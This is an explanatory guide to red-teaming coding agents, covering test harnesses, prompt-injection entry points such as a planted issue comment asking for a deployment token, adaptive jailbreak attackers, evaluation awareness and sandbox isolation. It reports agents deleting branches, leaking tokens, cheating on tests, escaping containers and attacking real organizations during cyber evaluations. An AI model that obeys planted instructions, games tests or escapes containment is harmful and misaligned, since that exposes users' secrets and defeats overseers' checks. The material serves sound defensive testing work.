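# Red-teaming coding agents: how to build the test harness and measure reliability

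## Coding agents and what a red-team test of one consists of

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools. It reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop, and stops when it has no more tools to call. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two examples. Developers give these programs bug reports and feature requests, usually with access to a shell and a file system, and often leave them to work alone. Red-teaming a coding agent means giving it real work in an environment that contains something hostile or misleading, and recording what it does.

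In one example of a red-team test, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes a test fail in a small repository. On the bug's issue page, an outsider has added a comment telling whoever fixes it to print the deployment token in the build log so that the maintainers can check the configuration. Anyone can read the build log on many public projects, so an agent that obeys the comment gives the token away. The tester has therefore replaced the token with a canary, a harmless marked dummy that unlocks nothing and reveals a leak if it turns up somewhere else.

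### The agent loop

The agent harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's context, offers it tools and authorizes its actions.

Context is all the text the model reads before it responds. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the context in Codex CLI contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions on file, the working directory and, at the end, the user's request.

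The model then either answers the user or proposes an action. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a design for an agent harness that resists planted instructions, writes a proposal as a pair (t, **a**), where t is a tool and **a** is its concrete arguments, such as the shell tool and the command that runs the test suite. The proposal is only text until the agent harness executes it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists checks the agent harness can make first, which are checking permissions, applying policy rules, validating the arguments or asking a human. If the action goes ahead, the agent harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again. Bolin notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the context grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

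In the example, the model proposes to open the issue. The agent harness permits this because reading looks harmless, and the outsider's comment enters the same context as the user's request. The token leaks only if, on a later pass through the loop, the model proposes a command that prints it and the agent harness executes that command, so either of them could prevent the leak.

For a session started by a developer, *Authority Is Not a String* classifies the user's request, the system prompt that the developer configured and the user's private settings as trusted. It classifies file contents, command output and any configuration file that a contributor to the repository can edit as untrusted. Because the model reads trusted and untrusted text together, the design also treats the model's own tool calls as untrusted requests.

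### Agent harness and test harness

Engineers also use the word "harness" for the system that runs a test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the "agent harness" (or scaffold) from the "evaluation harness". The evaluation harness, or test harness, sets up a test, runs the agent in it, scores the outcome and records the run.

A test harness always examines a model together with its agent harness and settings. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) checked six coding agents and found that each had a loop, tools, context management and some control over actions, but the control differed a good deal. Claude Code asks for confirmation before destructive actions, while another of the six relies on version control to make every step reversible. The same model could well cause damage in one and not in the other. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that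 an update to the agent harness can change the available tools, the handling of context or the point at which the loop ends, even when the model stays the same. Settings can affect both the agent harness and the model's input. In Codex, changing the approval mode alters what the agent harness will execute and also inserts a new message about permissions into the model's context.

A result such as "model X leaks credentials" is therefore incomplete. Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents*, a guide from a company that makes testing software, says a test should show which layer failed. The model's behavior is at fault if it followed the comment, but if the agent harness exposed a deployment token to a job that only had to fix a unit test, that is a separate fault that someone else has to repair.

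A test harness has five parts: a pinned target, an environment, a source of adversity, an oracle and a record.

Pinning the target means recording the exact model, the version of the agent harness and the settings. The environment is the repository plus everything else the agent can reach, such as environment variables, neighboring folders and network services. The tester must be able to restore it, because each trial (one attempt by the agent at one task) should start from a fresh copy. The source of adversity is whatever makes the work hazardous, such as the comment in this example, a misleading error message or just a vague request.

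The oracle is the procedure that decides whether the agent did the task and whether the attack took effect. The example needs two checks, one that runs the test suite and one that searches the build log for the dummy token. Neither check relies on what the agent says it did. Anthropic describes a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The record contains the prompts, tool calls, outputs and file changes needed to work out later why a trial went wrong.

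Promptfoo recommends writing down what the agent may and may not do before writing any test: which folders it may change, which environment variables it may read, whether it has network access, and which tests it must not weaken. The last item is easy to forget, but an agent can make a failing test pass by removing what the test checks, and an oracle that only looks for a passing result will count that as a fix.

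### Where hostile text gets in

An issue comment is one entry point among several. Sorted by what the attacker controls, as Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, sort them, they are:

- Repository and workflow files: source comments, documentation, configuration, issue threads. Anyone who can open an issue or get a change accepted can write here.
- Instruction and skill files, such as the AGENTS.md file in which a project tells agents how to behave. The agent harness loads these as guidance, so a planted line looks like any other house rule.
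- Tool descriptions and tool results. Descriptions sit in the context before the agent has done anything. Many tools come from outside through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, and an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a session. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, according to Bolin; MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.
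- Memory and knowledge stores. A false record about who may approve what, once in the store, can mislead the agent whenever it looks the matter up.
- Outside services and dependencies, including web pages, downloaded scripts and packages. A package can carry a hook that runs on installation, in which case the attack needs no persuasion at all: the agent only has to install what the task requires.
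- The user, who can type a harmful request directly.

A test that plants text in one of these places measures resistance there and nowhere else.

### Three sources of harm

The comment in the example is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider has planted in material the agent reads while working. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "agent hijacking" when such an instruction leads an agent into unintended, harmful actions. Agents are vulnerable to this because language models operate on text and have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024).

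Harm can also come from the user's own request. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) directly asked agents to run risky code, such as code that deletes the system's password file or kills a remote-login process. Such a test has no legitimate task to protect, so the right response is to refuse.

An agent can also cause harm through its own error or overreach, with a well-meaning user and no attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports such incidents from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster, and another attempted migrations against a production database. The post gives four reasons why an agent might act dangerously, and only prompt injection requires an outsider. The others are overeager initiative, honest mistakes about what a command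 will affect, and a misaligned model pursuing a goal of its own (which Anthropic said it did not then see in practice).

This division is now fairly standard. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, sorts earlier work into misuse, injection and harm under benign instructions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) likewise separates adversarial attacks from the risk that an uncompromised model does damage.

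Overreach is the hardest of these to define, because users rarely list what is off limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats it as a failure of authorization, in which the agent takes actions the user never sanctioned even though it could have finished the task within its scope. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) has more concrete labeling rules, which count an outcome as unintended if nobody explicitly asked for it, a careful and competent agent could have done the job without it, it violates a normal expectation of safety, and it comes from a plausible misreading or an excessive use of delegated control. For example, a user may well want an agent to delete the temporary files it generated, but deleting unrelated files in the same folder is excessive.

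Ordinary coding tests, which score task completion, count a run as a success even when it has side effects outside the task's scope, as *SNARE* (2026) observes. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested for these side effects and found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases on file-management tasks. On system tasks, they tampered with the environment in up to 53% of cases, for instance by running `git checkout` or installing dependencies. These are the highest rates in each category, not averages, and some of the behavior the benchmark counts, such as leaving behind a test script, is harmless. Inspecting individual runs is more informative. When asked to delete an irrelevant file, agents deleted the wrong one without checking which other files imported it.

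That deletion was both a reliability failure and a safety failure, because the agent's carelessness caused the damage. Reliability testing is therefore part of red-teaming. A tester can find such cases with the same harness that catches injections, by giving the agent ordinary jobs many times and checking more than whether each job's own tests pass.

### Scoring the example

Suppose the tester runs ten trials. The agent fixes the failing test in eight, and the dummy token appears in the build log in three. Utility, here the share of trials in which the agent completed the legitimate task, is 80%. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended effect occurred, is 30%.

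Other sources, such as Zhu and colleagues, instead define both rates as the share of individual checks passed. If an agent passes eight of a task's nine checks, the trial contributes eight passes out of nine, whereas an all-or-nothing rule would count it as a failure. Readers need to know which rule each benchmark used before comparing utility figures.

Each trial answers two yes-or-no questions, so it can end in four ways. One split of the ten trials that fits the totals is this:

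| | Token stays out of the log | Token appears in the log |
|---|---|---|
| **Test fixed** | 6 trials: the job is done and nothing leaked | 2 trials: the job looks done, and the token is public |
| **Test not fixed** | 1 trial: no fix and no leak | 1 trial: the agent served only the attacker |

Measuring only utility would miss the leaks. It would also count the two trials at top right as successes, though they are arguably the worst of the ten, because a user who sees a passing test has little reason to read the log.

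The attack success rate alone is just as misleading, because an agent that quits immediately gets 0%, the best possible score. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked. In the trial at bottom left, the agent may have recognized the comment as hostile, or it may have crashed before it opened the issue. Guo and colleagues score refusals and failed executions separately for this kind of reason.

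The two rates together don't show how many fixes came without a leak. With eight fixes and three leaks, that number could be five, six or seven. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore report a stricter figure, "utility under attack", which counts only cases where the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects. For the split in the table, it is 60%.

Trials with the comment removed are also worth running. They measure the agent's utility without an attack, which shows whether the comment makes the agent complete fewer fixes. They also show whether the agent ever prints the token unprompted, a real possibility given the GitHub token in Anthropic's incident log. Without these trials, a tester would attribute every leak to the comment.

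### From research benchmarks to shipped products

The early benchmarks date from 2024 and tested models inside research software. AgentDojo combined 97 user tasks, set in simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts, with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Models at the time solved fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack present, and attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. RedCode followed with 4,050 risky prompts for code execution, run in Docker containers against 19 agents built on three research frameworks. The RedCode paper criticizes AgentDojo for leaving out vulnerabilities that exist without an external attacker. The scores from both benchmarks are now out of date, but researchers still use AgentDojo as a platform, as in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

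Testers have since turned to the products that developers use. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on 17 July 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, commissioned the work and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, a setting in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded in the Auto-review setting and 19.03%, about three times as many, in Full Access.

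The zero result has several limitations. The attacks had been tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than on any of the tested models. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs supplied, which lacked the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions, and OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time the post appeared. The post also doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the agents finished in those trials, so readers can't weigh the attack success rates against the agents' usefulness. Simon Willison, an independent commentator who worries more about injection than about accidental damage, wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem.

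## Making adversarial tests: attackers that adapt and settings that look real

Trajectory Labs failed 720 times to hijack three Claude models, using attacks tuned on an older Claude model. Attacks tuned on the tested models might have done better. The models might also have recognized the scenarios as tests and been more careful than usual. A low attack success rate is only informative if the attacker was strong enough and the setting was believable.

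### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes attackers by what they can learn about the target. A non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defense and always uses the same prepared attack. An adaptive attacker queries the defended agent (for up to ten rounds in this paper) and revises the attack after each response. In the transfer setting, the attacker reuses attacks optimized against another agent and never queries the target. A benchmark with a fixed list of injections simulates a non-adaptive attacker, and Trajectory Labs' trials were close to the transfer setting.

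*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defenses on AgentDojo. Spotlighting marks off untrusted text, for example with delimiters, so that the model won't follow instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with AgentDojo's own fixed attacks, but above 95% for both defenses with an adaptive search. Human red-teamers also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

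The gap is so wide because a fixed test set contains only wordings that somebody thought of in advance. A defense that blocks those wordings scores well even if it blocks no others, but an attacker needs only one that works. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 without learning from the refusals would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker who used the refusals to choose the next wording should need fewer attempts.

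Fixed sets are still necessary for comparing versions of an agent. An adaptive attacker produces different attacks for every target, so its success rate depends partly on luck and on how long it kept trying. Rerunning it on a new version is therefore not the same test. With a fixed set, a tester can see which attacks the new version resists and which ones newly succeed. A high success rate on a fixed set is also enough to show that an agent is vulnerable, although a low rate is hard to interpret.

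### An attacker that learns from refusals

Several of the people behind the RedCode benchmark later automated the adaptive attacker. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RedCodeAgent*, built an agent whose job is to get other coding agents to run harmful code. It plays a malicious user, so it tests misuse and not injection by an outsider. Given a harmful goal, it works in a loop:

1. It searches its memory for the three past successes most similar to the new goal. The similarity score has a small penalty for every step the old attack took, so short successes rank higher.
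2. The attacking model, GPT-4o-mini, either sends a request to the target or first reworks the request with a tool. The tools include several published jailbreak methods (ways of rewording a request so that a model won't refuse it) and one that looks for different code with the same effect.
3. The target acts inside a container, and for RedCode's execution tasks a script inspects the result. The outcome is a refusal, a failed execution or a successful attack.
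4. The attacker receives the outcome with a reason, for example that the file it wanted deleted still exists, and tries again. It may take up to 35 iterations. After a success it writes a short reflection and stores the whole episode in memory.

The main test used RedCode's 810 requests for risky code execution. The baseline in the table is the attack success rate when the team sent those requests unchanged.

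| Target | Unchanged requests | RedCodeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 55.5% | 72.5% |
| ReAct agent | 56.7% | 75.9% |
| MetaGPT | 25.0% | 45.6% |
| Cursor | 62.6% | 72.7% |
| Codeium | 61.0% | 69.9% |

The first three targets are research or open-source agents, and the last two are commercial products. For Cursor and Codeium, the team replayed requests it had optimized earlier, so those two rows show results for transferred attacks.

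The difference was much larger on RedCode's 160 requests to write malware. OpenCodeInterpreter complied with 9.4% of the unchanged requests and 59.1% of the adapted ones. A tester who used only the unchanged requests would have thought this agent fairly safe.

The published jailbreak methods did surprisingly badly when used alone. On OpenCodeInterpreter, all of them scored below the unchanged execution requests, and one scored just 29.3%. Guo and colleagues explain that avoiding a refusal isn't enough in coding, because the agent must also write code that works. A garbled request can prevent that.

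RedCodeAgent also gets more attempts than a single-shot method, which could explain its lead even if it learned nothing. To check this, the team gave the jailbreak methods up to three rounds of optimization and three queries each, and the best of them reached 59.1%. They still had fewer attempts than RedCodeAgent's 35 iterations allow, but 91.1% of RedCodeAgent's successes took four steps or fewer. Those successes alone make up about 66% of all cases, so extra attempts can't account for the whole difference.

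### Freezing the attacks for a fair comparison

Adaptive attacks that work can be saved as a fixed set of tests. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. Their platform simulates more than 50 services in 14 domains, including Gmail, Slack, PayPal and GitHub, and can reset each one to any chosen state. An attacking agent receives a malicious goal and a check that inspects the simulated service for whether the goal was achieved. When an attempt fails, a separate judge works out why. If the target never read the injection, the attacker moves it, and if the target read and rejected it, the attacker changes the approach.

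The attacker had up to ten iterations to beat a surrogate, OpenAI's Agents SDK running GPT-5.1. The team then replayed a fixed selection of the successful attacks against eight other combinations of model and agent harness. The benchmark has 1,998 indirect attacks, 1,878 direct ones and 2,806 ordinary tasks for measuring utility.

When the team stated the malicious goals directly, almost all agents refused, and the success rate was close to zero. With the frozen attacks, the indirect success rate ranged from 17.7% for OpenClaw (an open-source personal assistant) with GPT-5.5 to 55.7% for Google's ADK with Gemini 3 Pro. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 25.2% overall but 56.0% in the coding domain, which is the more relevant figure for developers because they use Claude Code for coding.

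Success rates also varied by entry point. Across all attacks on Claude Code, injections into environment data such as emails succeeded 19.7% of the time, injections into tools 31.4%, and attacks that combined a planted skill with a planted tool 43.6%.

The frozen attacks make the comparison repeatable but not neutral. Chen and colleagues selected attacks that had beaten an OpenAI model in OpenAI's own agent harness, so the set may be harder on agents that closely resemble that surrogate. GPT-5.2 in the same SDK had an indirect success rate of 46.7%, and some of that could be due to its similarity to the surrogate. For the agents least like the surrogate, the rates probably understate what a dedicated attacker would achieve. The project also took about 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 in API credits, which most teams testing a new release can't spend.

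### Live execution without an adaptive attacker

Benchmark papers often use the word "dynamic", which can mean that the agent runs code while the attacks stay the same. In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) generated 57,000 test cases from 25 of RedCode's risk scenarios, using templates for four attack methods and three ways of expressing the harmful task. The templates don't change when the agent refuses. *CIBER* ran the cases in containers against two open-source code interpreters, with models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini.

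On tasks phrased in natural language, attacks succeeded 56.3% of the time on average. Forging the conversation history worked best, at 73.3%, followed by tampering with tool output, at 71.8%. Typing the harmful instruction directly worked 59.4% of the time, and hiding a trigger in the system prompt worked 20.3% of the time.

These rates assume very different amounts of access. An outsider who can comment on an issue usually can't rewrite the conversation history or the system prompt. The tool-output attack on OpenCodeInterpreter, one of the two interpreters, replaced the code that the model had just written, so the model had no chance to refuse, as Ba and colleagues acknowledge. The attack's 76.5% success rate on that interpreter is therefore weak evidence about the model's judgment. A test can also make an attacker too strong, by giving it access that no real attacker would have.

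### Generating the environment as well

Writing environments by hand is slow, so *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write them. The first module turns a seed task into a working program with data, rules and tools. The second writes long tasks for a user of that program. The third looks for places to attack, which are free-text fields that a tool can write to and the agent will later read.

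Before planting an injection, the attacking module watches the agent do the task in a clean environment and keeps only the fields that the agent reads. Without this step, a tester could easily record an injection as resisted when the agent never saw it. Only 28 of the 51 environments set aside for testing contained an injection point within the agent's path. The finished benchmark has 87 tasks and 512 tools, and a task takes 15.56 steps on average.

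Each injected task uses one of six fixed wrappers, which are ways of presenting the malicious instruction. Each attack success rate below is the share of automated checks passed.

| Wrapper | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Basic combined | 1.18% | 3.53% |
| Important template | 51.49% | 23.06% |
| Multi-turn | 33.43% | 24.19% |
| Decision hijacking | 44.82% | 36.28% |
| Reasoning criteria | 44.96% | 63.20% |
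| Tool selection | 59.14% | 32.56% |

The first row is the style that AgentDojo and another older benchmark used. A tester who tried only that style would conclude that both models were nearly immune. A fixed set also needs varied wrappers before it can be used to rank models, because GPT-5 looks safer than Gemini on the fifth wrapper but much less safe on the second and sixth.

Mou and colleagues also varied where the injections appeared. Injections were more effective when the agent met them early in the task and when they were in the last field of a tool's response. They were less effective in structured formats such as JSON than in free text. Even an attack that fails can keep the agent from finishing its legitimate work. GPT-4.1 completed 78.6% of that work in clean environments but only 41.3% under the multi-turn wrapper.

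ToolHazard adapts where it plants an injection but doesn't invent new wrappers. It also targeted general tool-using agents rather than coding agents. The paper describes it as a stress test that doesn't directly estimate production risk.

### Six commercial products, before and after an update

Researchers have also attacked six coding agents that developers use (Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae) through their tool interfaces. The attacker controlled a third-party tool that the user had connected, and tried to extract the product's hidden system prompt and to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice on the developer's machine. The researchers made up to ten attempts at each combination of product and model.

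The first attack succeeded on 19 of 25 combinations. The second worked at least some of the time on every combination in the original round. Injections borrowed from AgentDojo and two other benchmarks almost never worked on the same products, so here too, testing with only the standard set would have made the products look safer than they were.

The researchers then repeated the command attack on newer releases. It never succeeded on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7. On Cursor, it succeeded in at most 30% of attempts with any of the newer models. It succeeded every time on Cline, Windsurf and Trae with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

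The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to a design change. Claude Code and Cursor now show the model only the tools' names at first, so a planted description doesn't reach it. But the attack also failed every time on Cline and Windsurf with the same two Claude models, and the researchers don't report a comparable redesign for either. A good part of the improvement is therefore due to the models.

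The zeros apply to an attack that relies partly on the tool's description reaching the model. Any adaptive attack becomes a fixed one once people stop revising it, and an attacker starting from the new design would look for another way to get past that design.

### When the agent recognizes the test

A strong attacker doesn't help much if the agent recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. An agent that has it might adjust its behavior and, in the worst case, act well only while it believes someone is checking.

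Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20% of real jobs but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 95% of tests. The tester will see misbehavior in 5% × 20% = 1% of trials, the same rate as for an agent that misbehaves 1% of the time everywhere. The tester can't tell the two agents apart from these results, although the first misbehaves 20 times as often in real jobs.

This is a particular problem for automated audits, in which one model invents the situation that another model is in. The best-known tool for them is Petri, an open-source program that uses three models. An auditor tests a target, and a judge reads the finished transcript and scores the target's behavior. The auditor receives a seed instruction, which is a short description of the scenario to explore. It plays the user, writes the target's system prompt and tool definitions, and makes up the result of every tool call. It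 can also roll the conversation back and try something else, which makes it an adaptive tester. But the whole setting is invented, and invented codebases often contain details that show they aren't real.

### Measuring realism

One way to detect evaluation awareness is to count how often the target mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test, but this misses models that notice without saying so. Another way is to have a model rate the realism of the finished transcript. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. The model sometimes confidently labeled real work sessions as tests, and its ratings clustered around a few values, which makes small improvements hard to see.

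They preferred a comparison. Take one audit transcript and N transcripts from real use. Show a judge model the audit transcript paired with each real one in turn, and ask which of the two is the evaluation. The realism win rate is

realism win rate = (number of pairs in which the judge picks the real transcript as the evaluation) / N.

A rate of 0% means the judge identified the audit every time. If audits and real sessions were indistinguishable, the rate would average about 50%. The rate isn't the probability that the target was fooled, because the target sees only its own conversation, with no real one to compare it to.

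The experiment used five scenarios about reward hacking, which here means making a test pass by cheating. In each, the auditor set up a debugging job with a test that no honest fix could pass, and told the target not to modify the tests. Kissane and colleagues ran ten audits per scenario and compared each transcript with 25 sessions from the first author's use of Claude Code. With standard Petri, the average realism win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when they gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt.

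They also compared the library with Petri 2.0's realism filter, a separate classifier that blocks the auditor's unrealistic actions and prompts it to rewrite them. The library produced more realistic audits than the filter. A filter can reject an implausible codebase, but the auditor still has to invent the replacement.

### Two readings of a null result

Sonnet 4.5, the target, cheated about as often in the more realistic audits as in the others. There was no significant difference.

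That result may mean that cheap synthetic audits measure this kind of cheating well enough. If the model had cheated less because the old audits looked fake, it should have cheated more in audits that looked real.

The audits may also never have become convincing enough to change the model's behavior. Even with the library, the judge, which was the same model as the target with extended thinking turned on, spotted the audit in about two out of three pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behavior only when it is more than 99% confident that it is in a test or in deployment. The experiment was also small, with 50 audits per setting, so a difference of nearly 20 percentage points could be chance if the hack rate was near one half. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model known for frequent reward hacking, cheating increased slightly in the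 realistic audits, but the error bars were large.

The second reading is safer to act on. The result makes a very large effect unlikely for one model and one kind of cheating. It provides little evidence about a model that deliberately hides what it would do, which is why evaluation awareness is a concern.

Some scenarios look like tests even when their surroundings are realistic. In one, the target learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Even with the library, the realism win rate was near 0%. Rewriting the scenario with more plausible detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library as well raised it only to 19.3%. These figures come from a comparison with a more varied set of 30 real conversations, some of them harmful or strange. The judge also tended to rate real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary ones. Models seem to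 treat an unusual or dangerous situation as evidence of a test, so they may also suspect a test during a real attack.

### Auditing inside a real agent harness

Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes Dish, a tool that runs the target inside the actual agent harness instead of only copying the product's system prompt into an audit. It supports Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The target gets the product's own system prompt, tool definitions and format for inserting context, and the auditor talks to it as a user would. Meridian Labs developed Dish with the UK AI Security Institute's red team.

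Much is still simulated. When the target calls a tool, the auditor intercepts the call and invents a result, except for planning and bookkeeping tools, which run normally. The auditor can also rewrite the notes about the environment that the agent harness inserts into the conversation. It has to keep invented file contents consistent over a long session, because a contradiction between two files could reveal to the target that it is being tested. Meridian Labs' *Dish* partly addresses this by letting a scenario specify a container image with a real repository inside it, so that the target's file reads and shell commands return real content.

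Meridian Labs says that behavior under Dish is closer to what the deployed agent would do, but gives no measurement of the effect in either of its descriptions. The best evidence is indirect. Kissane and colleagues found that real system prompts and tool definitions made audits substantially more realistic even without real codebases, and Dish supplies both automatically. However, their shutdown result suggests a limit. Dish's built-in scenarios include shutdown resistance, sabotage and self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's control), and these situations are just as unusual when the agent runs in a genuine copy of Claude Code.

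### The token example, built twice

The example of the planted issue comment can be an obvious test or a plausible one, with the same comment in both.

In the obvious version, the tester writes a repository of three short files with no commit history, and the bug is a single wrong character. The deployment token's value contains the word "canary", although the project never deploys anything. The outsider's comment is the only one on the issue. In ten trials, the token never appears in the build log.

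The agent may not have leaked the token because it resisted the injection, or because it recognized that the project was fake. A leak would have been ambiguous too, because an agent that recognizes a dummy token has no reason to protect it, though the tester should still investigate one.

For the plausible version, the tester starts from a real open-source project, at the commit before a known bug was fixed, and keeps its history and build configuration. The agent runs in the real Claude Code or Codex. The build has a deployment step that needs a token, and the dummy token has the length and format of a real one but unlocks nothing. The tester keeps the list of canary values outside the environment. The outsider's comment appears in the middle of an ordinary discussion about the bug.

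The tester can check this setting with the realism win rate, comparing trials without the comment to transcripts of real bug-fixing sessions. The tester leaves out the comment because a request to publish a secret is suspicious anywhere, and a judge might pick out the transcript for that reason alone. If the trials look real without the comment, any remaining oddness comes from the attack, and a real attack would have it too.

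Ten trials without a leak are now stronger evidence, but they still test only one wording of the comment. The tester can next let an attacking model revise the comment after each refusal, for up to ten rounds, and report the success rate of the revised comments separately from that of the original. The tester then adds any revised comment that works to the fixed test set and runs it against the next version of the agent.

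## Keeping the test environment isolated

In the plausible version of the token example, a real coding agent runs commands in a real repository while an attacking model tries to make it misbehave. A successful attack may lead the agent to do something nobody planned for, so testers run the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that keeps the consequences inside the test.

The sandbox has to protect four things:

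- The host, which is the machine that runs the test harness.
- Outside systems, whose owners never agreed to take part.
- The other trials. A success rate over ten trials means little if the agent in the third changed the conditions for the fourth.
- The oracle. An agent that can edit the checks or look up the answer can earn any score.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use, and whether it can execute code), host, and network. A coding agent must run code, so testers rely mostly on host and network isolation. The other trials and the oracle need separate protection, because an agent can interfere with them without touching the host or the internet.

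### What each layer prevents

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists controls for developers who run coding agents on their own machines. A test harness needs nearly all of them, with a few changes.

The innermost layer is a fresh container for every trial. A container gives a program its own files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine. Starting every trial from the same container image prevents contamination between trials, so if the agent in trial 3 leaves behind a half-finished fix, the agent in trial 4 won't find it.

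The container runs inside a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. If an agent escapes the container by exploiting a kernel flaw or a careless container setting, it reaches only another disposable machine instead of taking over the host and the test harness on it.

The next layer blocks outbound network connections by default. This prevents the agent from sending data out, attacking outsiders, or looking up the answer. The repository in the token example is a real project, so the official fix for the bug is probably online.

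NVIDIA recommends enforcing such limits in the operating system. The agent harness can inspect a command before it runs, but it can't monitor what the command then does, such as when an approved script opens a connection. In a test, the agent harness is also part of the target, so containment shouldn't depend on it. A coding agent usually needs only one connection, to the model's API. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for outside organizations that test its models without the usual cyber safeguards. By default, their environments should allow only that connection, with the API keys kept outside.

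Real credentials don't belong in the sandbox, so the token in the example is a dummy. If the work needs a working credential, NVIDIA recommends supplying it without exposing it to the agent.

NVIDIA also blocks writes outside the project folder, because some files there run automatically later, and writes to the agent's own configuration files, because commands in them may run outside the sandbox. A tester can't always apply the second rule, because blocking those writes would interfere with testing whether an injection makes the agent edit its configuration. For that test, the harness should allow the edit in the disposable copy, record it, and make sure that nothing outside the container ever loads the file. The oracle's files should be kept where the agent can't write.

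After each trial, teardown removes the container and the virtual machine and revokes any credentials, so that code and secrets don't accumulate. It also has to remove anything the agent created elsewhere, such as an account on an outside service or a file on a shared server, because deleting the container leaves these in place.

### A sandbox inside a sandbox

AISI built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can break out of containers. A successful escape must do no damage, so the benchmark puts the container inside a virtual machine, as *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) explains. The agent starts in the container, and if it can report a secret text stored in the virtual machine's file system, it has escaped. The test harness runs on the host, outside the virtual machine.

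AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (March 2026) reports results on a benchmark of 18 scenarios, which range from simple misconfigurations to multi-step attacks on the kernel. Advanced models frequently escaped through misconfigurations that are common in practice, and the largest models also solved some intermediate scenarios. No model solved the hardest, which AISI estimates would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Every successful escape used a vulnerability that was already public.

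Success also rose with the number of tokens a model could use, by about the same amount for each doubling. A tester who raises the token limit to allow longer work therefore also gives the agent a better chance of escaping the test environment.

These results set a minimum for what a sandbox must withstand, and newer models have probably gone further. In July 2026, two agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI independently gained control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes on the same day. While AISI was developing its benchmark, a model found an escape route that the designers had overlooked.

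### How real organizations were reached in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI each reported that agents under test had acted against real systems. All these cases came from cybersecurity evaluations, in which the agent's job is to attack something and the testers have switched off some of the usual safeguards. The rates below therefore don't apply to ordinary coding tests, but the same design faults could occur in them.

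Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, across three incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated machine and retrieve a secret text. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor whose environments it used, had noticed.

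In four of the six runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, a model published a malicious package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. In the last, a model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others and compromised one, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

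Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which raised the count to seven runs. The first review had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cyber testing, and found no other case of similar severity.

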